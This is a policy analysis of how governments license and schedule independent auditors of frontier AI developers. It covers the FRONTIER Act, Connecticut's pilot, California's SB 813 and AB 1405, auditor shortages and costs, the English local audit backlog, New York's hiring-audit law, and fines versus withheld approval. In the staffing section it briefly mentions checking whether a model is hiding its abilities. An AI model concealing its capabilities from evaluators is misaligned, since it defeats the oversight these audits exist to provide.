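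The central body would have to rely on earlier evidence, such as near misses. It could also have a second team repeat some of each IVO's tests, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. Officials would then need enough expertise to know which tests matter, which weakens the argument that private bodies can supply the expertise the government lacks.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring licensed verification into federal law by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license IVOs. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the bipartisan bill, which was introduced in July 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

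The bill provides for two reviews. One is an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The developer chooses the auditor, who needs no licence. The audit applies to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include some laboratories with expensive models and few sales, which the Illinois revenue test leaves out.

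Licensed IVOs would carry out the other review, at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to judge whether a developer's safety framework and practices are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, so a company could fail for having a weak framework even if it followed that framework perfectly.

The standard IVOs would apply is very broad. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of both. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model, since one might put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other at 1%. A developer could then look for an IVO with a more optimistic view of AI.

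**Getting a licence.** An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, methods, staff qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision. The review would cover methods as well as credentials, unlike the FTC's check on Facebook's assessor in 2012.

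**Choosing the IVO.** The developer would hire its own IVO from the licensed pool, and the Under Secretary couldn't veto its choice. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and funding but leaves the details to the Under Secretary. It doesn't set a minimum contract length or require rotation, so a developer could change IVOs after a critical report.

**Setting the dates.** The IVO would decide how often to report based on the risks, but would have to report at least once every six months. If it decided that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held, it would have seven days to issue an extra report. The Under Secretary could order additional assessments at any time, for example to repeat an IVO's work or follow up an incident. The wording might allow the Under Secretary to send a different IVO, but it isn't explicit.

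The bill also contains a small example of central approval for a schedule. Developers must send the government summaries of the risks from their internal models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule "agreed to by the Under Secretary". This agreement requirement, which the similar Illinois clause lacks, would let the Under Secretary refuse a slow timetable.

**Delivering the report.** The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer couldn't see the finished version first and negotiate changes. If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would then have up to a week to say whether those plans were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to report to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy. Officials could read the unredacted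 report and rule on whether the developer had redacted too much.

**Losing a licence.** The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used methods that had become obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't made. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to report problems, and possibly to list every conceivable one.

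However, the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade cautious firms to apply, but it would leave an IVO with little to lose except its licence and reputation. The insurance proposal would instead make whoever hires the evaluator pay for the damage.

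A developer that broke its duties under the licensing scheme could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. Illinois auditors have no similar way to report a risk to an official who can stop a developer.

The IVO duty might take a long time to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received a licence. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never start. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, to report each year on the number and capacity of IVOs, so Congress would at least find out about a shortage.

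### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has enacted a voluntary version. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026), Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's broad AI law on 27 May 2026. Another act from the same session replaced that law's IVO pilot with a similar one that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Each applicant chooses which harms to address and proposes a definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it. The commissioner then decides whether the proposed standard is strict enough.

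Developers don't have to take part. Their incentive is that they can show a court their verification if a private party sues them over an injury or property damage, as long as the harm falls within the scope that the state approved for their IVO. The court can't consider the verification if the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or didn't make the corrections it required. Developers also can't use verification as a defence against the state, which seems sensible because a lenient IVO could otherwise protect its clients from the officials who oversee it.

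There is no fixed audit interval, but each IVO must reassess a model after a material change and suspend the model's verification if necessary. The commissioner can withdraw approval from an IVO whose process is ineffective or misleading, that isn't independent, or whose continued participation isn't in the public interest. Approval can also end if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

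The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then the commissioner may have approved a few IVOs, and those IVOs may have verified a few models, but there will be little evidence about whether the models are safer. The state will probably learn more about how many developers volunteer.

The same legislation, Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), requires data brokers (companies that sell personal information) to hire independent auditors every three years from 2031. The state can demand the report within five business days. Legislators were evidently willing to require audits where they thought the duty was clear enough to check.

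### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813, California's bill on IVOs, on 9 September 2026, after legislators had removed most of its original powers. The Institute for Law and AI incorrectly wrote that the bill had failed.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks how the California bill changed. In an early version, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year periods. If one of these bodies had certified a model that later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version gave the job of approving these bodies to a new AI safety commission. The final version gives that job to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department, and doesn't include the presumption.

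Support for the bill grew as it became weaker. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and later accepted the final amendments by 37 to 0. Removing the legal protection may have won over some opponents, though the votes alone don't prove this.

The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Grounds will include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

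The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. It sets no audit dates, and an IVO's annual report to the state covers the IVO's methods and funding, not its findings about clients. If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Designation could still matter if insurers or large customers began to require it. Senator McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework", although Connecticut had enacted its pilot more than three months earlier.

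A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more generally. According to the text published by CalMatters, from 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. Applicants describe their services, standards and certifications, and the agency publishes the information. The agency doesn't test applicants' competence, and the register must include a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

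Stricter rules apply after registration. Auditors can't assess their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's controls couldn't then audit them. Individuals can't audit a former employer within a year of leaving if they worked there on the matters under review, and can't negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

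Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them. This avoids duplication, but an accountancy board may struggle to judge whether one of its members tested an AI model properly.

| Scheme | Who licenses or registers | Who selects the auditor | How often | How an auditor loses its status |
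|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer, from the licensed pool | As the IVO decides, at least every six months | Misleading plan, lost independence, obsolete methods or missed failures |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Nobody | The developer | Annually | No licence to lose |
| Connecticut pilot | Consumer protection commissioner, up to five IVOs | The developer, if it takes part | No fixed interval; again after a material change | Ineffective methods, lost independence, a broken condition or the public interest |
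| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants an IVO | No audit required | Grounds include conflicts, misrepresentation and security lapses |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | The company under audit | Depends on other laws | Any violation, after notice and a chance to respond |

All of these schemes let the developer choose its auditor in routine cases. They would make the worst auditors harder to hire, but the developer could still choose the most lenient auditor that qualifies.

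### Which body should do the approving

A federal agency could apply one set of rules nationwide and handle classified information about weapons risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has staff who test frontier models. But the department also promotes American business, and the president can fire its leaders at will.

State attorneys general have investigators and can take a company to court, but few employ AI specialists. If they also approved auditors, a developer they sued could cite its approved auditor's work in its defence. If several states each required their own approved auditor, a developer might face overlapping audits of the same models. The FRONTIER Act gives attorneys general a more suitable role, in which they can receive reports and bring cases but do not choose the auditors.

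An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would understand the technology best and could start quickly, but its members would be approving their own auditors. American accountants once relied heavily on self-regulation, with large firms reviewing one another's work. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Congress created the PCAOB later that year.

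An independent standards board, modelled on the PCAOB, could write the standards that AI audits now lack, license auditors and inspect their files. A compulsory levy could fund it. Congress would have to create the board, which would then need time to hire people and write its first standards. In the long term, it would probably be the best body to license auditors. A government agency would be better placed to appoint investigators after an emergency, since it can act on secret intelligence and give orders to a company.

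A government could also do some of the auditing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in other industries to decide which AI audits should be public. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors, under public oversight, could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. A comparison of case studies can't prove that the same division would work for AI, but it gives a sensible rule for when approving a private auditor isn't enough.

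### Objections to central approval

A regulator can become too close to the firms it supervises. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on training exams. An AI regulator would recruit from a smaller group of experts, many of whom could earn far more at a developer. California's working groups on IVO standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, which will bring in useful knowledge but also give the industry a say in the rules.

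Waiting periods for departing officials and published reasons for each approval would help reduce the risk of capture. That risk is a weaker argument for leaving the choice of auditor entirely to developers, because they would then control the choice without having to capture the central body.

Political interference is harder to deal with. A government could refuse every auditor nominated by a company that had criticized it, or send a friendly one to a company whose owner supported the president. Independent boards can also come under political pressure. In July 2025 the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down at the request of the SEC's new chair. A law could limit interference by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal. Drawing the auditor by lot from a licensed pool would also leave officials with less discretion, though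 they could still abuse their power over who enters the pool. In England, a central body appoints most local councils' auditors, so ministers don't choose them case by case.

Approval can also cause delay. If the regulator took 30 days to review each nominee and rejected two, the third couldn't start for 90 days. That is longer than either gap between OpenAI's main releases in the second half of 2026. The regulator could largely avoid this delay by approving an auditor for three years, along with a calendar and a list of events that trigger extra reviews. After a new release or a break-in, the auditor could start immediately and would only have to notify the regulator.

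The most serious practical problem may be a lack of expertise. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. Approving audits done by others should take far fewer people, but even a basic register costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the state's scheme.

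An approving body without technical staff would tend to judge applicants by their size and reputation. It would probably have approved PwC for Facebook, and might have rejected METR, a small nonprofit that understands frontier models much better. Expert panels like those in the FRONTIER Act could help with licensing decisions, which are occasional and allow time for discussion. They would be less useful for spotting a gap in a developer's audit plan two weeks before the audit starts, so the body would still need some permanent staff able to spot such gaps.

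## Whether a schedule can be carried out and enforced

A regulator can approve an auditor and a schedule without knowing whether anyone has the staff to meet it. Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI. Schedules have also failed in two older audit systems. In England, a central body appointed the auditors of most councils, but many of the audits finished years late. In New York City, employers had to publish yearly audits of their hiring software, but researchers found very few.

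### How many auditors there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist organisations that externally assess frontier AI probably had only "a few hundred" full-time employees in total. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, but a developer can't hire a government body as its auditor.

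The total has probably risen since then. Accenture, for example, has started work as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, and other large firms may follow. If "a few hundred" meant 300 and the field has grown by a quarter to a half, there would now be about 375 to 450 specialists. If a third of them were free to do audits, with the rest doing research or working for governments, that would leave 125 to 150 people. The growth rate and the one-third share are guesses, so the true number could easily be half or double that.

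Demand has risen too. METR now has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI. If neither had hired anyone since January, METR would have 12% to 29% of its staff working with one client, and Apollo 30% to 40%. The six companies that signed the White House Accord also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

The total number of auditors doesn't show which skills are scarce. Ordinary security auditing is well established, so a lead auditor could fairly easily find people to test a developer's office network. Far fewer people know how to protect model weights or judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, so even experienced evaluators would be doing much of a company-wide audit for the first time.

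Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. Specialists without full accreditation could do limited technical jobs under a lead auditor. Auditors may also need some legal protection, because a small nonprofit could refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer might sue it over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to auditors who followed good practice, and would avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue.

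Some in the industry doubt that Illinois will have enough auditors. According to the law firm Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the state had no "infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators" for the audits. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, pointed to large international accounting firms. Those firms have plenty of staff, but most of the firms would have to draw on the same small group of AI specialists.

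### What the audits cost

Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate" the cost of each assurance level, and add that they do so with very high uncertainty:

| Level | Rough cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | One engagement of several weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | One engagement of several months |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Continuous access and specialised technical checks |

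These figures are good enough to estimate whether a schedule would cost millions or billions, but not to set a levy. The cost depends on the scope of the audit, and nobody has yet done the deeper kinds. Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the systems become more dangerous, which could cancel the saving.

### A year of audits for five developers

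Suppose a regulator schedules audits for five developers that each release four major models a year. Each developer has one company-wide AAL-2 audit, at $1 million, and an AAL-1 review of every release, at $300,000 to $600,000 each. The five company-wide audits cost $5 million and the 20 release reviews cost $6 million to $12 million, for a total of $11 million to $17 million.

That is $2.2 million to $3.4 million per developer, which is less than 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and about 4% to 6% for one with $60 million. The total could be well above $17 million, because $1 million is the low end of the AAL-2 estimate.

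Staff are harder to find than money. If a company-wide audit takes ten people four months and a release review takes five people two months, including preparation and writing up, the schedule needs 400 person-months of work, split equally between the two types. If each auditor can spend ten months of the year on audits, that requires 40 auditors. In January, METR and Apollo together had about 36 to 70 staff.

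Forty people are enough only if the work is spread out. The regulator could start the company-wide audits in January, March, June, August and November, so that no more than two ran at once, occupying at most 20 people. If releases came at even intervals, no more than four release reviews would overlap, occupying another 20.

If the regulator instead made all five company-wide audits due at the end of March, they would all run from December to March and need 50 people. With the release reviews, the schedule would need 70 auditors for those four months and only 20 for the rest of the year. Firms don't want to pay 50 specialists for the eight months when they aren't needed, so they would probably hire fewer people and finish late, or do less thorough work.

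| | Cost | Auditors needed if company-wide audits are staggered | Auditors needed if they all fall due together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four releases per developer | $11–17 million | 40 | 70 |
| Eight releases per developer | $17–29 million | 60 | 85 |

Staggering audits makes them harder to compare. A developer audited in November might look safer than one audited in January only because the whole industry had improved. The regulator could reduce this problem by asking every developer for the same short set of figures on the same day.

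The regulator also can't stagger the release reviews, because developers choose their release dates and may launch within days of each other. If all five released a model in the same week, the reviews would need 25 people at once. Individual reviews can also take longer than planned. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators lose time to software faults and strict limits on how fast they can query a model, and that developers sometimes update a model during a test, which invalidates the earlier results. Spare auditors would help with both problems.

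Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies. If all of them followed the schedule described here, they would need about 96 auditors, most of the 125 to 150 who might be available. The Illinois law doesn't require release reviews, so the real need will be smaller. But the duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028 for every company that already qualifies, and no official can assign them different months, so many of them may be looking for an auditor at the same time.

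### The backlog in English local audit

Councils and other local public bodies in England share a financial year, which ends on 31 March, and a deadline for publishing audited accounts. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA, 2026) appoints auditors for more than 450 of them from firms that have won contracts. A council in the scheme therefore can't choose a lenient auditor.

The audits still ran late. Only 9% of local bodies received their 2020/21 audit opinions on time, according to the UK's National Audit Office (NAO, 2023), which audits public spending for Parliament. By November 2022, 632 opinions were outstanding. The government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* reports that just 1% of local bodies published audited accounts for 2022/23 by the original deadline. The backlog eventually reached almost 1,000 audits, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (*More local government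 bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions*, 2026).

A shortage of auditors was a large part of the reason the audits were late. The NAO reports that two firms held 59% of the market by value for the contracts running from 2023/24 to 2027/28, down from 70% in the previous period, but the new round had added only one firm overall. The Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, found that PSAA's fee scales rose by 238% in one year, mostly because of higher basic prices. This suggests that the earlier fees had been too low to attract enough auditors.

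Councils may have caused some of the delay by producing their draft accounts late, but the NAO had no published data on how often this happened. Late drafts do not explain the latest problems well, because 98% of bodies had published draft accounts for 2024/25 by 5 November 2025, almost four months before auditors had to report (ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Central appointment itself probably didn't cause the delays in England. By June 2024, auditors had completed 32% of the 2022/23 audits in England, compared with 88% in Scotland and 91% in Wales. Public bodies appoint the auditors in Scotland and Wales too, but they also employ many auditors of their own. An appointing body with its own staff can move people to a late audit, while PSAA has to rely on the firms it appoints.

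In July 2024 the government announced a series of statutory "backstop" dates by which auditors had to give an opinion, whether or not they had finished. An auditor without enough evidence could issue a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion on the accounts. A disclaimer doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong.

Publication improved quickly. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website reports that 84% of opinions met the first cut-off, 87% met the second and over 91% met the third. PSAA's figures for the bodies in its scheme show how much auditing lay behind those opinions:

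| Result at the cut-off | 2023/24 audits, February 2025 | 2024/25 audits, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean opinion | 39% | 40% |
| Disclaimed because time ran out | 47% | 41% |
| Qualified because time ran out | 2% | 9% |
| Disclaimed or qualified for other reasons | 2% | 2% |
| Not delivered | 10% | 8% |

In 2026, more auditors could offer a qualified opinion, which covers the accounts except for specified parts. This was progress, but the share of clean opinions barely changed. Missing the deadline didn't usually lead to a better audit either. Of the 31 further opinions for 2023/24 that auditors delivered in the year after the February 2025 cut-off, 26 were also disclaimers.

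One disclaimer also makes the next more likely, because an auditor who has no assurance about last year's closing figures can't fully rely on this year's opening figures. EY, one of the appointed firms, writes that most bodies that met the cut-offs still received disclaimers because of unfinished work and gaps left by earlier years. In November 2024 the NAO also disclaimed the accounts for the whole UK government for the first time, and it has since disclaimed them twice more. The audit firm Grant Thornton attributes the first of these disclaimers directly to the English backlog.

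The cut-offs were still justified, because without them auditors would have kept working through very old accounts while new ones piled up. The government also began a five-year programme to restore full assurance. By November 2025 almost half of local bodies had clean, up-to-date opinions, according to the local government ministry's letter to councils, *Rebuilding of Audit Assurance* (2025). PSAA will hand over its role to a new Local Audit Office. Its *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* gives autumn 2026 as the earliest likely date.

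**Appointing AI auditors when they are scarce.** A central body can assign only the auditors available, so it should ask each audit firm how many it has before setting any dates. It should also pay enough to bring in new firms, and it could employ a small team of its own to take over late audits. If it still had too few auditors, it would do better to examine the most dangerous systems properly than to schedule a full set of audits that ended in disclaimers.

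AI auditors would also find it harder to catch up on late audits, because a developer might delete a model and its logs within months, whereas a council's invoices from 2021 still existed in 2024. If an AI audit is late, the regulator should at least order the developer to keep the model and the relevant records until the auditor arrives.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test them every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tools. These audits mostly compare how often a tool favours people from different groups, so they are much simpler than an audit of a frontier developer.

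For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that gave the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An investigator who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool or has put the report on an obscure page. The researchers call this "null compliance", because they could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

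The reports that employers did publish may not be typical. Nearly all had scores above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected the less successful group at least 80% as often as the most successful one. American employers commonly treat a score below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum score, but an employer with a bad result had good reason to keep it private, because a discrimination case could cost far more than the fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

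The city had limited means to catch employers that took the risk. The law gave the city's consumer and worker protection agency no power to look for violations itself, so the agency relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of no complaints. The agency also kept no central collection of audit reports.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the responsible city agency had enforced New York City's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Their article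 appeared on the blog of a consultancy that benefits when more employers need audits under the law.

A regulator would have an easier job with frontier developers, because there are few of them and the Illinois thresholds are numerical. But outsiders usually don't know how much computing power a company used for training, so a developer could quietly decide that the law didn't apply to it. A regulator could prevent this by publishing a list of the developers it considers covered, with the date each audit is due. Any company that trained a model near the threshold but believed it was exempt would have to file a signed explanation. An investigator who found no audit report could check the list to see whether one was due, and a company that lied about its exemption would have made a false statement to the state.

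### After the auditor reports

A schedule should specify what the developer does with the audit report and by when. For example, auditors might visit Developer X in March, give it ten working days in May to correct factual errors in the draft, and deliver the final report on 1 June. Brundage and colleagues propose recording a company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final report, so that readers can see what the auditor changed and why.

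X then has until 1 July to answer each recommendation in writing. If it accepts one, it gives a deadline and names the person responsible. If it rejects one, it tells its board and the regulator why. Developers should be able to reject recommendations, because auditors make mistakes and some fixes create new risks.

The auditor also needs to check that X does what it promised. Suppose the report finds that on-call staff can dismiss a security alert without telling anyone, and X agrees that a second person will approve every dismissal from 1 September. Before closing the recommendation, the auditor should look at a sample of alerts from September and October rather than rely on a new policy document. It could do this during the next release review, without arranging another visit. The regulator could publish the number of overdue recommendations at each developer even if the details had to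 stay secret.

**Late and refused audits.** The rule for a missing audit should depend on who caused the delay. Otherwise a developer could slow down its auditor and then blame the shortage of auditors. PSAA already separates opinions that auditors disclaimed because time ran out from those they disclaimed for other reasons. An AI regulator could use a similar distinction to decide what happens next:

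| What happened | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|
| The auditor ran out of staff | Allow one short extension, then send a reserve auditor; the developer pays no penalty |
| The developer handed over records late | Fine the developer for each day of delay |
| The auditor finished without enough evidence | Publish "no conclusion" with the reason, and set a date for the missing work |
| The developer refused access without a good reason | Have the auditor report the refusal and assume the worst about whatever it couldn't see |
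| The developer refused the whole audit | Publish the refusal and withhold approval for new releases |

Brundage and colleagues support the rule on refused access, which they base on standards in financial auditing. Under this rule, a developer gains little by hiding a bad test result, because the auditor will assume the result was bad. They would also have an arbitrator settle disputes quickly, since some refusals are justified. For example, a developer might reasonably withhold the details of a weapons test from an auditor without a security clearance, but it should then show them to an auditor who has one.

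An audit in which the auditor reaches no conclusion must not count as completed. Otherwise a regulator could report, as English ministers can, that more than 90% of audit opinions were published on time, even though fewer than half were clean.

**Publication and redactions.** The public version should mark every redaction and give its reason, such as a trade secret or an unfixed security flaw, and the auditor should say whether it agrees. The auditor's name, the assurance level, the overall conclusion and any refusal of access should never be redacted. Brundage and colleagues also propose a public website that lists each company's lead auditor, safety policies and latest audit conclusions, so that researchers wouldn't have to search for them as the New York students did.

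Many redactions could expire. A developer has a good reason to hide a security flaw in June, but much less reason once it has fixed the flaw in August. If each redaction had a review date, the public report would become more informative over time. The regulator would need the full text from the start to judge whether a redaction was still justified.

### Fines and withheld approval

A fine is easy to adjust and does not interrupt a useful service, but a wealthy developer may treat it as a fee. The highest penalty in Illinois is $3 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 80 minutes. A fine set as a share of revenue would be harder for such a company to ignore. At 1%, it would pay $200 million, while a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $5 million.

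A regulator with the power to withhold approval could instead stop a developer from releasing a new model until the audit is done. The cost to the developer grows with the value of the model. If a new model would raise the company's $20 billion annual revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost it about $19 million in revenue. Withholding approval also protects the public directly by keeping the unaudited model off the market, whereas a company that pays a fine can keep selling it.

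The main danger is that a shortage of auditors would stop the whole industry. If English councils had needed a clean opinion before they could operate, about 60% of those in PSAA's scheme would have had to close in February 2026. A regulator facing closures on that scale would almost certainly grant exemptions, and developers would learn not to expect it to withhold approval. The regulator should therefore withhold approval only when the developer caused the delay.

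Withholding approval would also put more pressure on the auditor, because a developer would fight hard over an unfavourable sentence that could cost it $19 million a week. This makes it even more important that the developer doesn't choose or pay the auditor. Blocking a release would not affect a model that the company uses only internally. The regulator would need a separate power to restrict what such a model may do, for example by removing its permission to change the company's code.

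Governments could try milder sanctions first. The British government publishes lists of local bodies that miss audit deadlines. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI services for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would affect only developers that want public contracts.

The regulator could reasonably publish a notice on the day an audit became overdue, impose daily fines based on revenue after 30 days, and withhold approval for new releases after 90. If the developer refused to admit the auditor, the regulator would withhold approval for new releases immediately. Hospitals and businesses may depend on existing products, so these could stay on sale unless the regulator had evidence of an immediate danger.

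Even Illinois's milder penalties could face a challenge in court. Akerman, writing before the governor signed the law, expected opponents to argue that it compels speech, that its definitions are too vague or that it burdens interstate trade. Akerman thought the law was fairly well placed to survive, partly because the required disclosures are factual and the law covers only the largest developers. It didn't expect courts to seriously consider these arguments until mid-to-late 2027, which could leave developers and auditors only a few months to prepare for the first audits.
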